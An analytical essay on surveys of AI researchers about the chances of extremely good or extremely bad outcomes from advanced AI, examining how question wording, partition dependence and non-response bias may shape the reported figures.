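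Answers to another question followed the same up-and-down pattern. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI with a slightly wrong goal could do great harm by giving people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. The share who called this one of the most important problems in the field was 5% in 2016, 21% in 2022 and 13% in 2023. The 2022 sample therefore seems to have contained an unusually large number of very worried people, and the high mean for "extremely bad" was not a quirk of one question. These answers cannot show whether the whole field was more worried that summer or more of its worried members completed the survey.

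#### Different people

The population being sampled also changed. In 2016, the survey team contacted 1,634 authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, which implies a total of about 8,500. At most about a fifth of those 8,500 could have been among the 1,634 contacted in 2016. Much of the difference between the 2016 and 2022 answers may therefore come from newcomers to the field rather than from earlier respondents changing their views.

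Surveying the same people again is the best way to tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because new people responded. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 by writing to everyone who had answered in 2016, keeping the original definition of HLMI for this group. The 68 people who answered the five-outcome question both times had an average score of 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019. With so few people, the margin of error is almost 0.2 in either direction, so the result rules out a large change but not a moderate one. The comparison also covers only the years before the answers became more pessimistic.

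In 2022, AI Impacts recontacted people who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey, but its account of the 2022 results does not include their answers. Until someone reports them, there is no evidence on whether individual researchers became more worried between 2019 and 2022.

### The 2024 survey

The comparison above ends in October 2023 and leaves out the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts covers in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. When a forum user asked for newer figures in July 2025, Katja Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025).

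Without the 2024 answers, the comparison cannot show whether the fall in the mean for "extremely bad" continued, stopped or reversed. The 2023 figures are a weak guide to what AI researchers expect today, because the survey came before most of the progress behind current AI systems. Even AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, appeared months after the survey closed.

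## Experiments on wording and answer categories

Every survey in the series offered the same five outcomes, so comparing years cannot show how much those categories shape the answers. The 2023 survey allows a partial check because, near the end, it also asked directly about human extinction, in one of three versions chosen at random. Respondents gave catastrophe at least as much probability in answer to this question as in the five-outcome one, so the five categories cannot be the only source of their worry. However, psychology experiments suggest that a question's format can lead people who think an event is very unlikely to give it a probability of about 5%. Such an effect would matter far more for researchers' stated worry than for their optimism.

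### Three direct questions about extinction

Respondents to all three versions estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the general version and human inability to control future advanced AI systems in the loss-of-control version. The 100-year version was the same as the general one, but covered only the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues gave the general version to about half of the respondents and each of the others to about a quarter. The last row of the table repeats the five-outcome result for comparison.

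| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" in the five-outcome question | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The shares in the last column must include answers of exactly 10%, because the median for the loss-of-control version was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of people had answered above 10%.

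The loss-of-control result is illogical because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity. The general version also covers others, such as a war that people deliberately fight with AI weapons, so its probability cannot be lower, yet its mean was about 3 points lower. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment should produce groups with nearly the same views, and the gap is larger than its margin of error of a little over 2 points. The 2022 survey had a similar gap, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%, although only about 150 people answered each version.

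Naming a cause may make the catastrophe easier to picture. People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI, which would justify a higher number. A few words raised the mean by a fifth and doubled the median. The doubling overstates the change, because the share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, just enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

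The 100-year version got slightly lower answers than the general one, as it should, with a mean of 14.4% compared with 16.2%. Taken literally, these means imply that researchers expect almost nine-tenths of all extinction risk from AI to fall within the next century. Some may well believe that, but others probably paid little attention to the time limit.

Wording had even larger effects on answers to the survey's questions about timing. The pooled forecast gave HLMI, which covers every *task*, a 50% chance by 2047, but the forecast for automating every *occupation* did not reach 50% until 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. HLMI forecasts also depended on the answer format. Respondents who named the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

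One change of wording made no detectable difference to people's answers. Among respondents who were asked how much priority society should give AI safety research, half saw an extra example of such research, about biased AI models. AI Impacts also tested draft questions on people who explained their reasoning aloud as they answered. This method is good for catching misunderstandings but is less likely to catch influences that respondents don't notice.

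### The pull towards equal shares

*Partition dependence* is the tendency of probability judgments to drift towards an equal share for each category offered. Suppose someone who knows nothing about next week's weather is asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day. They may think of two possibilities, that it will or that it won't, and start from 1/2. If they are asked instead how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they may think of seven possibilities and start from 1/7, even though the event is the same.

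Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated this in 2003 with groups of mostly 20 to 70 people. In one study, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested a simple yes or no, and 23% when it suggested a field of candidates. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these studies with 603 Americans, after fixing their methods and criteria in advance. They found the effect again in the job study and in most of the others that asked for a probability, but it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for it in one of the weather-style questions or in a study where people chose between bets instead of stating probabilities. The effect is therefore probably real, but it varies with the situation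 and may influence the probabilities people state more than the choices they make.

The experiments most similar to the AI survey are in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005), because participants assigned probabilities to a list of events that covered every possibility. Fox and Clemen found a bias towards equal probabilities in five studies. They suggest that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They found that none of the other explanations they considered, such as confusion about what a category means, could fully account for the results.

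The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. There is little reason to assume that AI researchers are immune. They know a lot about AI, and many work with probabilities every day, but the question is about the long-run fate of humanity, and nobody has learned from experience how often civilisations with HLMI flourish or die out. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025), which models the difference between what people believe and what they report, lists public survey design among the things partition dependence affects.

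### What the pull would do to the five outcomes

A simple equation describes the effect. If a question has *n* categories and a person's real belief in one of them is *p*, the probability they report is

reported probability = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)*p*.

Lambda (λ) is the strength of the pull. At λ = 0, people report exactly what they believe, and at λ = 1, they ignore their beliefs and give every category the same share. The equation follows the approach in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008), which models a judgment as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that every category has an equal share.

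Take a researcher who believes there is a 1% chance of an extremely bad outcome. With five categories and λ = 0.2, the reported probability is

0.2/5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

The researcher's real belief is 1%, but the data would almost certainly show 5%. The next table shows the equation's results for other beliefs.

| Real belief | Reported if λ = 0.1 | Reported if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
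| 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 11% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 47% | 44% |

These values of λ are only illustrations. The pull raises any belief below 20%, the equal share for five categories, and lowers any belief above it, so it would also inflate small probabilities of "extremely good" outcomes. A researcher who was certain that HLMI would be good on balance, but not extremely good, would report 84% for that outcome and 4% for each of the other four. In the data, this researcher would appear to have some hope of the best outcome and some fear of the worst.

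If λ were 0.2 for everyone, the 2023 median of 5% for "extremely bad" would correspond to a real belief of 1.25%, and the median of 10% for "extremely good" to 7.5%. The means would change less. The mean for "extremely bad" would fall from 9% to about 6%, and the mean for "extremely good" would rise from 23% to about 24% because it was above the equal share.

The pull would not change who counts as a net optimist. It adds the same amount, λ/5, to each of the two good outcomes and each of the two bad ones, so these additions cancel when the bad total is subtracted from the good total:

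reported good − reported bad = (1 − λ) × (believed good − believed bad).

The difference shrinks, but its sign stays the same for any λ below 1. This bias therefore does not affect the finding that 68% of respondents expected more good than harm, and the average respondent would be slightly more optimistic than the published means suggest.

The finding that many optimists also take catastrophe seriously is much more vulnerable to this bias. With λ = 0.2, someone who really believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome would report 8%. Because people prefer round numbers, respondents who reported at least 8% would mostly be the 38% who answered 10% or more, a smaller group than the 58% who answered 5% or more. Among net optimists, the share who really believed the chance was at least 5% could then fall from 48% to as low as 19%.

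The 2023 answers also show that λ cannot be 0.2 for everyone. Under the equation, nobody affected by the pull could answer 0%, yet 36% of respondents gave 0% to at least one of the two extremes. If the equation applies at all, λ must have been zero for them. More generally, a person's λ cannot be larger than *n* times their lowest answer, which limits it to 0.05 if that answer was 1% and 0.25 if it was 5%. The bias may therefore be absent in a large group of researchers and strong in another, so subtracting the same amount from everyone's answers would be a mistake.

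### Comparing the two kinds of question

Respondents were no less worried when they answered direct questions that did not offer the five categories. The medians for the direct questions were 5% or 10%, and the means were well above the 9% for "extremely bad". This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that researchers mention catastrophe only because the survey gives it its own category.

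The direct questions got higher answers, but this does not rule out partition dependence, because the theory predicts that difference. A direct question implies two categories, extinction or no extinction, so the equal share is 50% instead of 20%. With λ = 0.2, a real belief of 1% then becomes an answer of 10.8%.

A λ of 0.24 and a real average belief of about 5.5% would produce both means, 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general version. But if everyone had a λ of 0.24, no answer to the general version could be below 12%, and the median was 5%. So this calculation at most describes an average over people with very different values of λ, and it holds only if both questions are about the same event.

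The questions ask about slightly different events. The direct questions do not assume that HLMI exists, and they include harm from weaker AI. A researcher could reasonably give a higher answer to a direct question if they feared weaker AI most, or a lower one if they doubted that HLMI would ever arrive.

Respondents also answered the direct question after they had put a number on "extremely bad", so the two answers are less independent than they look. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava et al., 2016) examines surveys in which experts enter probabilities online or in a workbook without an interviewer. Its model includes both a pull towards equal shares and a pull towards the expert's own earlier answers. A researcher who had written 5% for "extremely bad" may have written 5% again a few minutes later to be consistent. The matching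 medians are therefore weaker confirmation than two separate groups would have provided.

A better test would vary the number of categories at random. One group could get the usual five, while another got seven, with "extremely bad" split into extinction, permanent disempowerment and other disasters. If λ were 0.2 and researchers gave these three a total of 1%, the second group would report a total of

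0.2 × 3/7 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.094, or 9.4%,

compared with 4.8% in the first. If the two groups reported about the same total, partition dependence would not be a serious problem for this survey. Grace and colleagues gave all their respondents the same five categories, so the 2023 data cannot settle the matter.

### Percentages and odds

An experiment on the public showed a far larger effect. In 2023 Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, reported on two ways of asking college graduates about extinction. When the team asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it listed the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Yarrow (2025) notes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's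 "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the second figure is 750,000 times smaller. Yarrow describes the question as being about human extinction by 2100, while Grace and colleagues describe it as being about existential risk from AI.

The experiment changed two things at once, so the result cannot be attributed to either alone. The lightning example encourages people to think of extinction as less likely than a lightning strike, which pushes the answer below 1 in 300,000. The "1 in X" format makes it as easy to type a million as a hundred, whereas people giving a percentage rarely think of going below 1%. Neither median clearly reflects what respondents believe. Most of them had probably never had a number in mind for the chance of human extinction, and each format led them to make one up in a different way.

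If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the survey's 5% would mean very little. Katja Grace replied to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Her first argument is that rounding is unlikely to explain the 5%, because a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1.

That is a good reply to the idea that people round tiny numbers up, but partition dependence can raise their answers without any rounding. With five categories and λ = 0.2, a belief of 0.0001% becomes an answer of 4%. A respondent might also use 5% to mean "unlikely, but not impossible".

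Grace's second argument is that if 5% really meant less than 1%, it is unclear what answers like 10% or 50% would mean, and many people gave such answers. It would be odd if these were all confused attempts to write tiny numbers, and just as odd if they were sincere but hardly anyone believed the chance was about 5%. This seems her most convincing point. If every 2023 answer below 10% for "extremely bad" really meant zero, the median would drop to zero, but the mean would probably fall only from 9% to about 7%, because most of it comes from people who gave 10% or more.

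She also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that even if it proved common, answers given as odds would not necessarily be more reliable. Finally, if a little context were enough to bring people's estimates down to one in millions, those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower estimates than everyone else, since they would have come across other rare risks along the way. In the survey, their estimates were not lower. This last argument is weaker, because they may have thought about the subject because they were worried. Grace and colleagues add that researchers' quantitative training may make their answers less prone to such large swings, which is plausible but untested.

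Yarrow cited the experiment while criticising a different survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute. One of that survey's authors replied that the experiment shows a problem with measuring very low probabilities, not a general effect of how questions are phrased. If that is right, the problem is limited to the small numbers in the 2023 survey. A lightning example is very unlikely to move a researcher from 60% for good outcomes to one in a million, but the odds format might change the many answers of 1% to 5% for the worst outcome. Giving that format to a random half of the next survey's respondents would be a simple way to check.

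### What "extremely bad" may cover

Neither the five-outcome question nor the direct questions measure the probability of literal extinction alone, so even a perfectly measured 5% would not be an estimate of it. The five-outcome question mentions human extinction only as an example. The direct questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, because Grace wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people survive.

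The probability of extinction alone may be a good deal lower than the headline figures. Grace says there is some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. In written comments, some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction, and a number of them described outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. In her experience, AI researchers also tend to express more concern about other issues. AI Impacts summarises the written comments without counting them, so it is unclear how many respondents had other disasters in mind.

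Other answers in the 2023 survey make it plausible that some respondents counted outcomes other than human extinction as extremely bad. Of the people who rated particular dangers over the next thirty years, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would leave billions of people alive, and many respondents would surely call it extremely bad. The ratings may combine how likely and how terrible people found each danger, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the 9% mean each danger accounts for.

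Grace and colleagues instead suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or severe disempowerment, because answers to the direct questions were close to those for "extremely bad". The medians were close, but the means were 14% to 19% for the direct questions and 9% for "extremely bad". If "extremely bad" covers extinction, disempowerment and other disasters, respondents should have given it a higher probability than they gave in the direct questions, unless much of the danger comes from AI weaker than HLMI. Some respondents may also have thought that disempowerment need not be extremely bad, for instance if machines made all the important decisions and people lived long and comfortable lives. Because the gap has several possible explanations, the similar medians are weak evidence of what respondents imagined.

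Grace warns that summarizing these answers as a "risk of extinction" can be misleading if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind, especially since extinction and disempowerment may suggest different causes. "Extinction" might make a reader think of a virus or a war, while people could lose control of their future peacefully, by gradually handing decisions to machines. A more accurate summary is that the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to an outcome they considered comparable to extinction.

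### What "extremely good" may cover

The best category has received much less scrutiny than the worst, although its example is vaguer. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" describes a rate of improvement rather than a final state like extinction. The past two centuries, in which child deaths fell and incomes rose across most of the world, could reasonably count as such growth. A researcher who expects HLMI to bring two more centuries of similar progress could therefore put most of their probability on "extremely good", while another who expects the same future but reserves that category for the end of disease and poverty might choose "on balance good".

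The two examples are therefore not equally extreme. Extinction is about the worst possible outcome for humanity, but rapid growth in flourishing is far from the best. This may partly explain why the mean for "extremely good" was 23% and the mean for "extremely bad" only 9%. Weak evidence against this explanation comes from Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, which gave no example for its best category and found a mean of 24%, almost the same as in 2023. But that survey questioned different people and defined HLMI differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

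The 2023 survey included three direct questions about extinction but none about an extremely good outcome. It could have included questions about how likely AI is to end extreme poverty or double healthy lifespans, for example, with a time limit in the question for a random half of respondents. Without such questions, the 23% mean for an extremely good outcome depends on a single wording, and readers cannot tell whether respondents expect a somewhat richer world or a completely different one.

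## Who answers, and whether that changes the result

About 85% of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not answer the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's worry, an error called non-response bias. The available checks make a very large bias unlikely, but with a moderate one, the field's true median for "extremely bad" could still be below 5%.

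### The case against the sample

Grace (2024) announced the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A commenter called lilly replied that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. The commenter also said that respondents were probably younger, more academic and more familiar with AI Impacts than those who didn't respond, and that some medical journals only publish surveys with response rates above 60%.

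A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a survey sent to over 20,000 people was about 10%. In May 2024 another team sent neutrally worded emails to authors from many of the same conferences and got 6.2%, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), and a large 2025 survey of AI researchers got 4%. But other surveys with low response rates may be biased too, so the comparison does little to show that the 15% who answered are representative.

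The organisers' reputation makes the objection stronger. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, attacked the 2022 survey in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023). She pointed out that AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and that much of AI Impacts' other money came from effective altruist funders. Grace herself had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Weiss-Blatt's main charge was that the research was biased. But researchers who know this background and think the fear is silly also have a reason to ignore the invitation.

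Weiss-Blatt also complained that only 149 people answered one of the two extinction questions in 2022 and only 162 answered the other. This is a weaker point because the survey assigned these questions at random, so the small samples add a margin of error of about 8 percentage points but no bias of their own.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) names two people who did not take part in the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Only Dietterich's reason is directly linked to opinions about risk. *Future progress in artificial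 intelligence* reports a similar refusal from the first survey, in which a conference keynote speaker told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there could hold different views, and a higher response rate would not fix the omission because it concerns whom the team invited.

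While some expect the bias to exaggerate worry, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who think AI will change the world, for better or worse, may be more likely to answer than those who find the subject overblown. In that case, the survey would overstate how likely researchers think extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are, and how much they mix hope with worry.

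### How much bias it would take

A low response rate leaves room for bias but does not create it. Suppose a share *r* of the people invited respond, and a view is held by a share *s* of respondents and a share *n* of non-respondents. The share of the whole group with that view is

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *n*.

If *s* and *n* are equal, the survey gets the right answer at any response rate. In 2023, 15% responded and 58% of them gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. If non-respondents were half as likely to do so, their share would be 29%, and the share of the whole group would be

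0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × 0.29 = 0.33, or 33%.

The share would fall from a majority to a third. The response rate alone rules out very little, because the share would be 9% if no non-respondent gave at least 5% and 94% if all of them did.

For the 33% scenario to be true, about 26% of worried researchers (those who give at least 5%) would have had to answer the survey, compared with about 9% of the others, so worry would have had to make people nearly three times as likely to respond. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to lilly that a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey that described its topic as progress in AI, and that even a twofold effect would surprise him. The biggest known differences between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were around 1.5-fold, and he thought an effect of about that size in either direction was a reasonable guess.

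The next table applies such effects to the 2023 answers, on the assumption that a researcher's chance of responding depends only on whether they give "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to respond | Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% | Gave it at least 10% | Net optimists | Net optimists who gave it at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% | 68% | 48% |
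| 1.5 times | 48% | 31% | 71% | 38% |
| 2 times | 41% | 27% | 73% | 32% |
| 3 times | 31% | 20% | 75% | 24% |

This kind of bias would make researchers look less optimistic than they are, so it doesn't undermine the finding that most expect more good than harm. It would also overstate the share of optimists who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but even with a threefold effect, that share would still be about a quarter.

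The median is more sensitive to who responds. It drops below 5% once worried researchers are about 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, an effect that Christiano considers quite ordinary. Even then, nearly half of the field would be at 5% or above.

### What people knew before they opened the survey

Worry about AI can affect the response rate only if people can guess that the survey is about risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that few people would have learned much from the links, since the abstract of the 2016 paper is about timing and the 2022 results page mentions extinction only some way down.

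Grace also tried different logos and affiliations in 2022, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and no logo. The logos all drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches and changed other parts of the email as she went. Similar response rates could also come from different groups of people. A MIRI logo might attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics, leaving the rate unchanged. A proper test would compare the answers given under each logo.

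Paying people gives them a reason to respond that is unrelated to their opinions. For the 2023 pilot, Grace's team offered $50 to a random 5% of its addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. These measures probably reduced any bias, but $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so the payment may have made the sample more junior.

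The audience at a 2026 Harvard event had chosen the topic for themselves. Before the event began, they answered nearly the same question as the survey's general version about extinction, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5%. AI researchers in the 2023 survey had averaged far less, at 16.2%. Self-selection is only one of several possible explanations for the gap, because the audience was not made up of AI researchers, answered more than two years later, and chose a range instead of typing a number.

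### What people did once they had opened it

Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the survey, and 492 of them answered nothing. The other 82% never opened it, so most non-respondents can't have been reacting to questions they had just read, although some, like Dietterich, may have known the questions from previous years.

Offended sceptics are most likely to be among the 492. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them would have given "extremely bad" less than 5%, including them would only lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. That assumption is harsh, since many of them were probably just busy.

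Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, still got answers from 90%. Grace calculates in the FAQ that the medians on extinction would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had quit early and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the question.

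She also treats the low dropout rate as indirect evidence about the people who never started. If questions about catastrophe deterred many researchers, more of them should have quit when they reached those questions. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who has spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 for finishing it may put up with questions that would have stopped them from starting.

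### Respondents with little interest in the subject

If enthusiasts for AI safety had flooded the survey, many respondents should have had a strong interest in it. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer that the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Suppose all of these people gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, and remove every one of them. The share among the remaining respondents is

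(57.8 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3) = 0.53, or 53%.

So a majority remains even without them, and some of the people removed would belong in a fair sample anyway.

The *FAQ* also looks separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the direct questions about extinction was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so this is the best evidence that the median isn't due to very worried people choosing to respond.

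Removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't correct for sceptics who didn't respond. Researchers who have hardly considered the subject but think it sounds like science fiction could be missing from the low-thought group too, which would make that group's median too high.

There is hardly any evidence on how many such people there are. In 2024 AI Impacts invited tens of thousands of people and added a link that let them say why they were declining, which 12 did. Two of the 12 declined partly to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Grace suggests that motives like these might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many.

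Suppose that 10% of non-respondents stayed away for such reasons and would all have given "extremely bad" less than 5%, while the other 90% resembled the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to 53%. If two in twelve non-respondents stayed away for such reasons, as in the tiny poll, the share would be just under 50%. Grace is right that the effect would be small, although it would bring the median close to the 5% threshold.

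### Groups that took part less often

After the 2022 survey, a member of the team wrote in a forum discussion, *2022 ai expert survey results*, that there were no data on selection bias and no obvious way to get any. Another participant suggested looking up the characteristics of people who had not responded. The team did this in 2023, comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

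| Group | Relative participation | How its answers differed | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Slightly more hopeful | Hope slightly too low |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme in both directions | Both extremes slightly too high |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Hardly at all | Very little |
| Researchers from Asia | 84% | More hopeful, but with a higher median for extinction | Hope and worry both slightly too low |

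The first two percentages compare a group's share of respondents with its share of non-respondents, and the last two compare its response rate with the rate for everyone invited. The two measures differ little because there are so many non-respondents. For Asia, the answers come from people who did their undergraduate degrees there.

These gaps shift the result in different directions, and none shifts it much alone. Women made up about a tenth of both samples. If they had been half as likely as men to give "extremely bad" at least 5%, giving them their proper share would lower the total only from 58% to about 56%, and the real difference between men and women is probably far smaller. Busy senior people do seem to reply less often, as Mitchell said. But among respondents who began their doctorates by 2003, 55% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, so more replies from them would not have changed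 the result much.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, wanted the team to correct for these gaps by weighting, which means counting each answer from an underrepresented group more. He expected this to change the results only slightly. Weighting would be worth doing, but it assumes that the industry researchers who ignored the survey think like those who answered it. If sceptics in every group were less likely to respond, the weighted figures would be as biased as the originals.

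### What a better-paid sample could show

Finding out what reluctant people think requires getting some of them to answer. lilly suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each $100. Grace's *FAQ* likewise says the team could pay some respondents much more than $50 and measure the effect.

Imagine that such an offer, made to a random subsample, raises the response rate from 15% to 45%, and that the share giving "extremely bad" at least 5% turns out to be 48% instead of 58%. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for more, the share among the people whom only the extra money persuaded is

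(0.45 × 0.48 − 0.15 × 0.58) ÷ (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.43, or 43%.

If the remaining 55% of researchers resembled these reluctant respondents, the figure for the whole field would be about 45%. If the subsample's figure were also 58%, the usual respondents would seem to be a fair guide to at least the next 30% of the field. Inviting 1,000 people would be enough to measure the subsample's share to within about 5 percentage points. Comparing citations or job titles cannot reveal the opinions of people who otherwise stay silent.

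Raising the response rate that far is difficult. Grace told lilly that she had tried offering $100 in 2022 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Grace gave no figures, and lilly found the result hard to believe. Personal appeals have not worked much better. In the first survey, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, urging them to reply to help measure bias, and three did. Their forecasts gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to settle this. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* does not report what the three thought about good and bad outcomes.

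## Surveys of general attitudes and public statements by researchers

Some survey teams have asked AI researchers for an overall verdict on AI, or for the policies they prefer, without asking for probabilities. As in the ESPAI, pessimists were a minority. Very few researchers named human extinction as their greatest worry, which mostly doesn't conflict with the ESPAI because people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first.

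In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the risk of losing control of AI, and several researchers gave warnings under their own names. Many of these people work on the most advanced systems, and they spoke long after the 2023 ESPAI closed, but their statements cannot show how common such views are.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risks

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what its University College London team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team took author names from 43,325 papers in an online repository and emailed a random 99,516 of those authors in June 2024. They offered no payment and closed the survey after a month. They analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, about three-quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations.

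Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or roughly balance them, and 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers doubted that AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the UK public.

The 87% includes everyone who thought the benefits and risks were about equal, so it is not the share of optimists. The 9% is easier to compare with the ESPAI, where up to 32% of respondents in 2023 were net pessimists. Part of the gap is probably because the ESPAI asks about HLMI, while the London team asked about AI in general, which includes software that people already use. A researcher can believe that AI does more good than harm today and still expect HLMI to turn out badly. Respondents who were torn could also easily choose the middle option.

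Asking researchers only whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who expects a 90% chance of good outcomes and a 10% chance of a neutral one could answer yes, and so could a researcher who expects a 90% chance of good outcomes and a 10% chance of human extinction.

The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the ESPAI's framing undermines its findings because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that the organisation running the ESPAI focuses on existential risk. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that the London survey had a 4% response rate, compared with 15% for the ESPAI. Grace also says that the London survey did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and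 that it apparently left out a fifth of its completed questionnaires.

These response rates are calculated differently. The 4% covers only the questionnaires that the London team analysed, while the ESPAI's 15% covers everyone who answered at least one question. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. Comparing completed questionnaires is fairer, and gives rates of about 5% for the London survey and 14% for the ESPAI. The ESPAI's rate is still much higher, but the gap is smaller than in Grace's figures. The London team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, which presumably explains most of the missing fifth.

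Pessimists were a minority in both surveys, and the disagreement between the two teams makes this shared result more convincing. AI Impacts has a reputation for worrying about extinction, while the London team thinks such worries get too much attention. If each survey had mainly attracted people who agreed with its organisers, the two would be biased in opposite directions.

### What worries researchers most

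The London team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 1.4% wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

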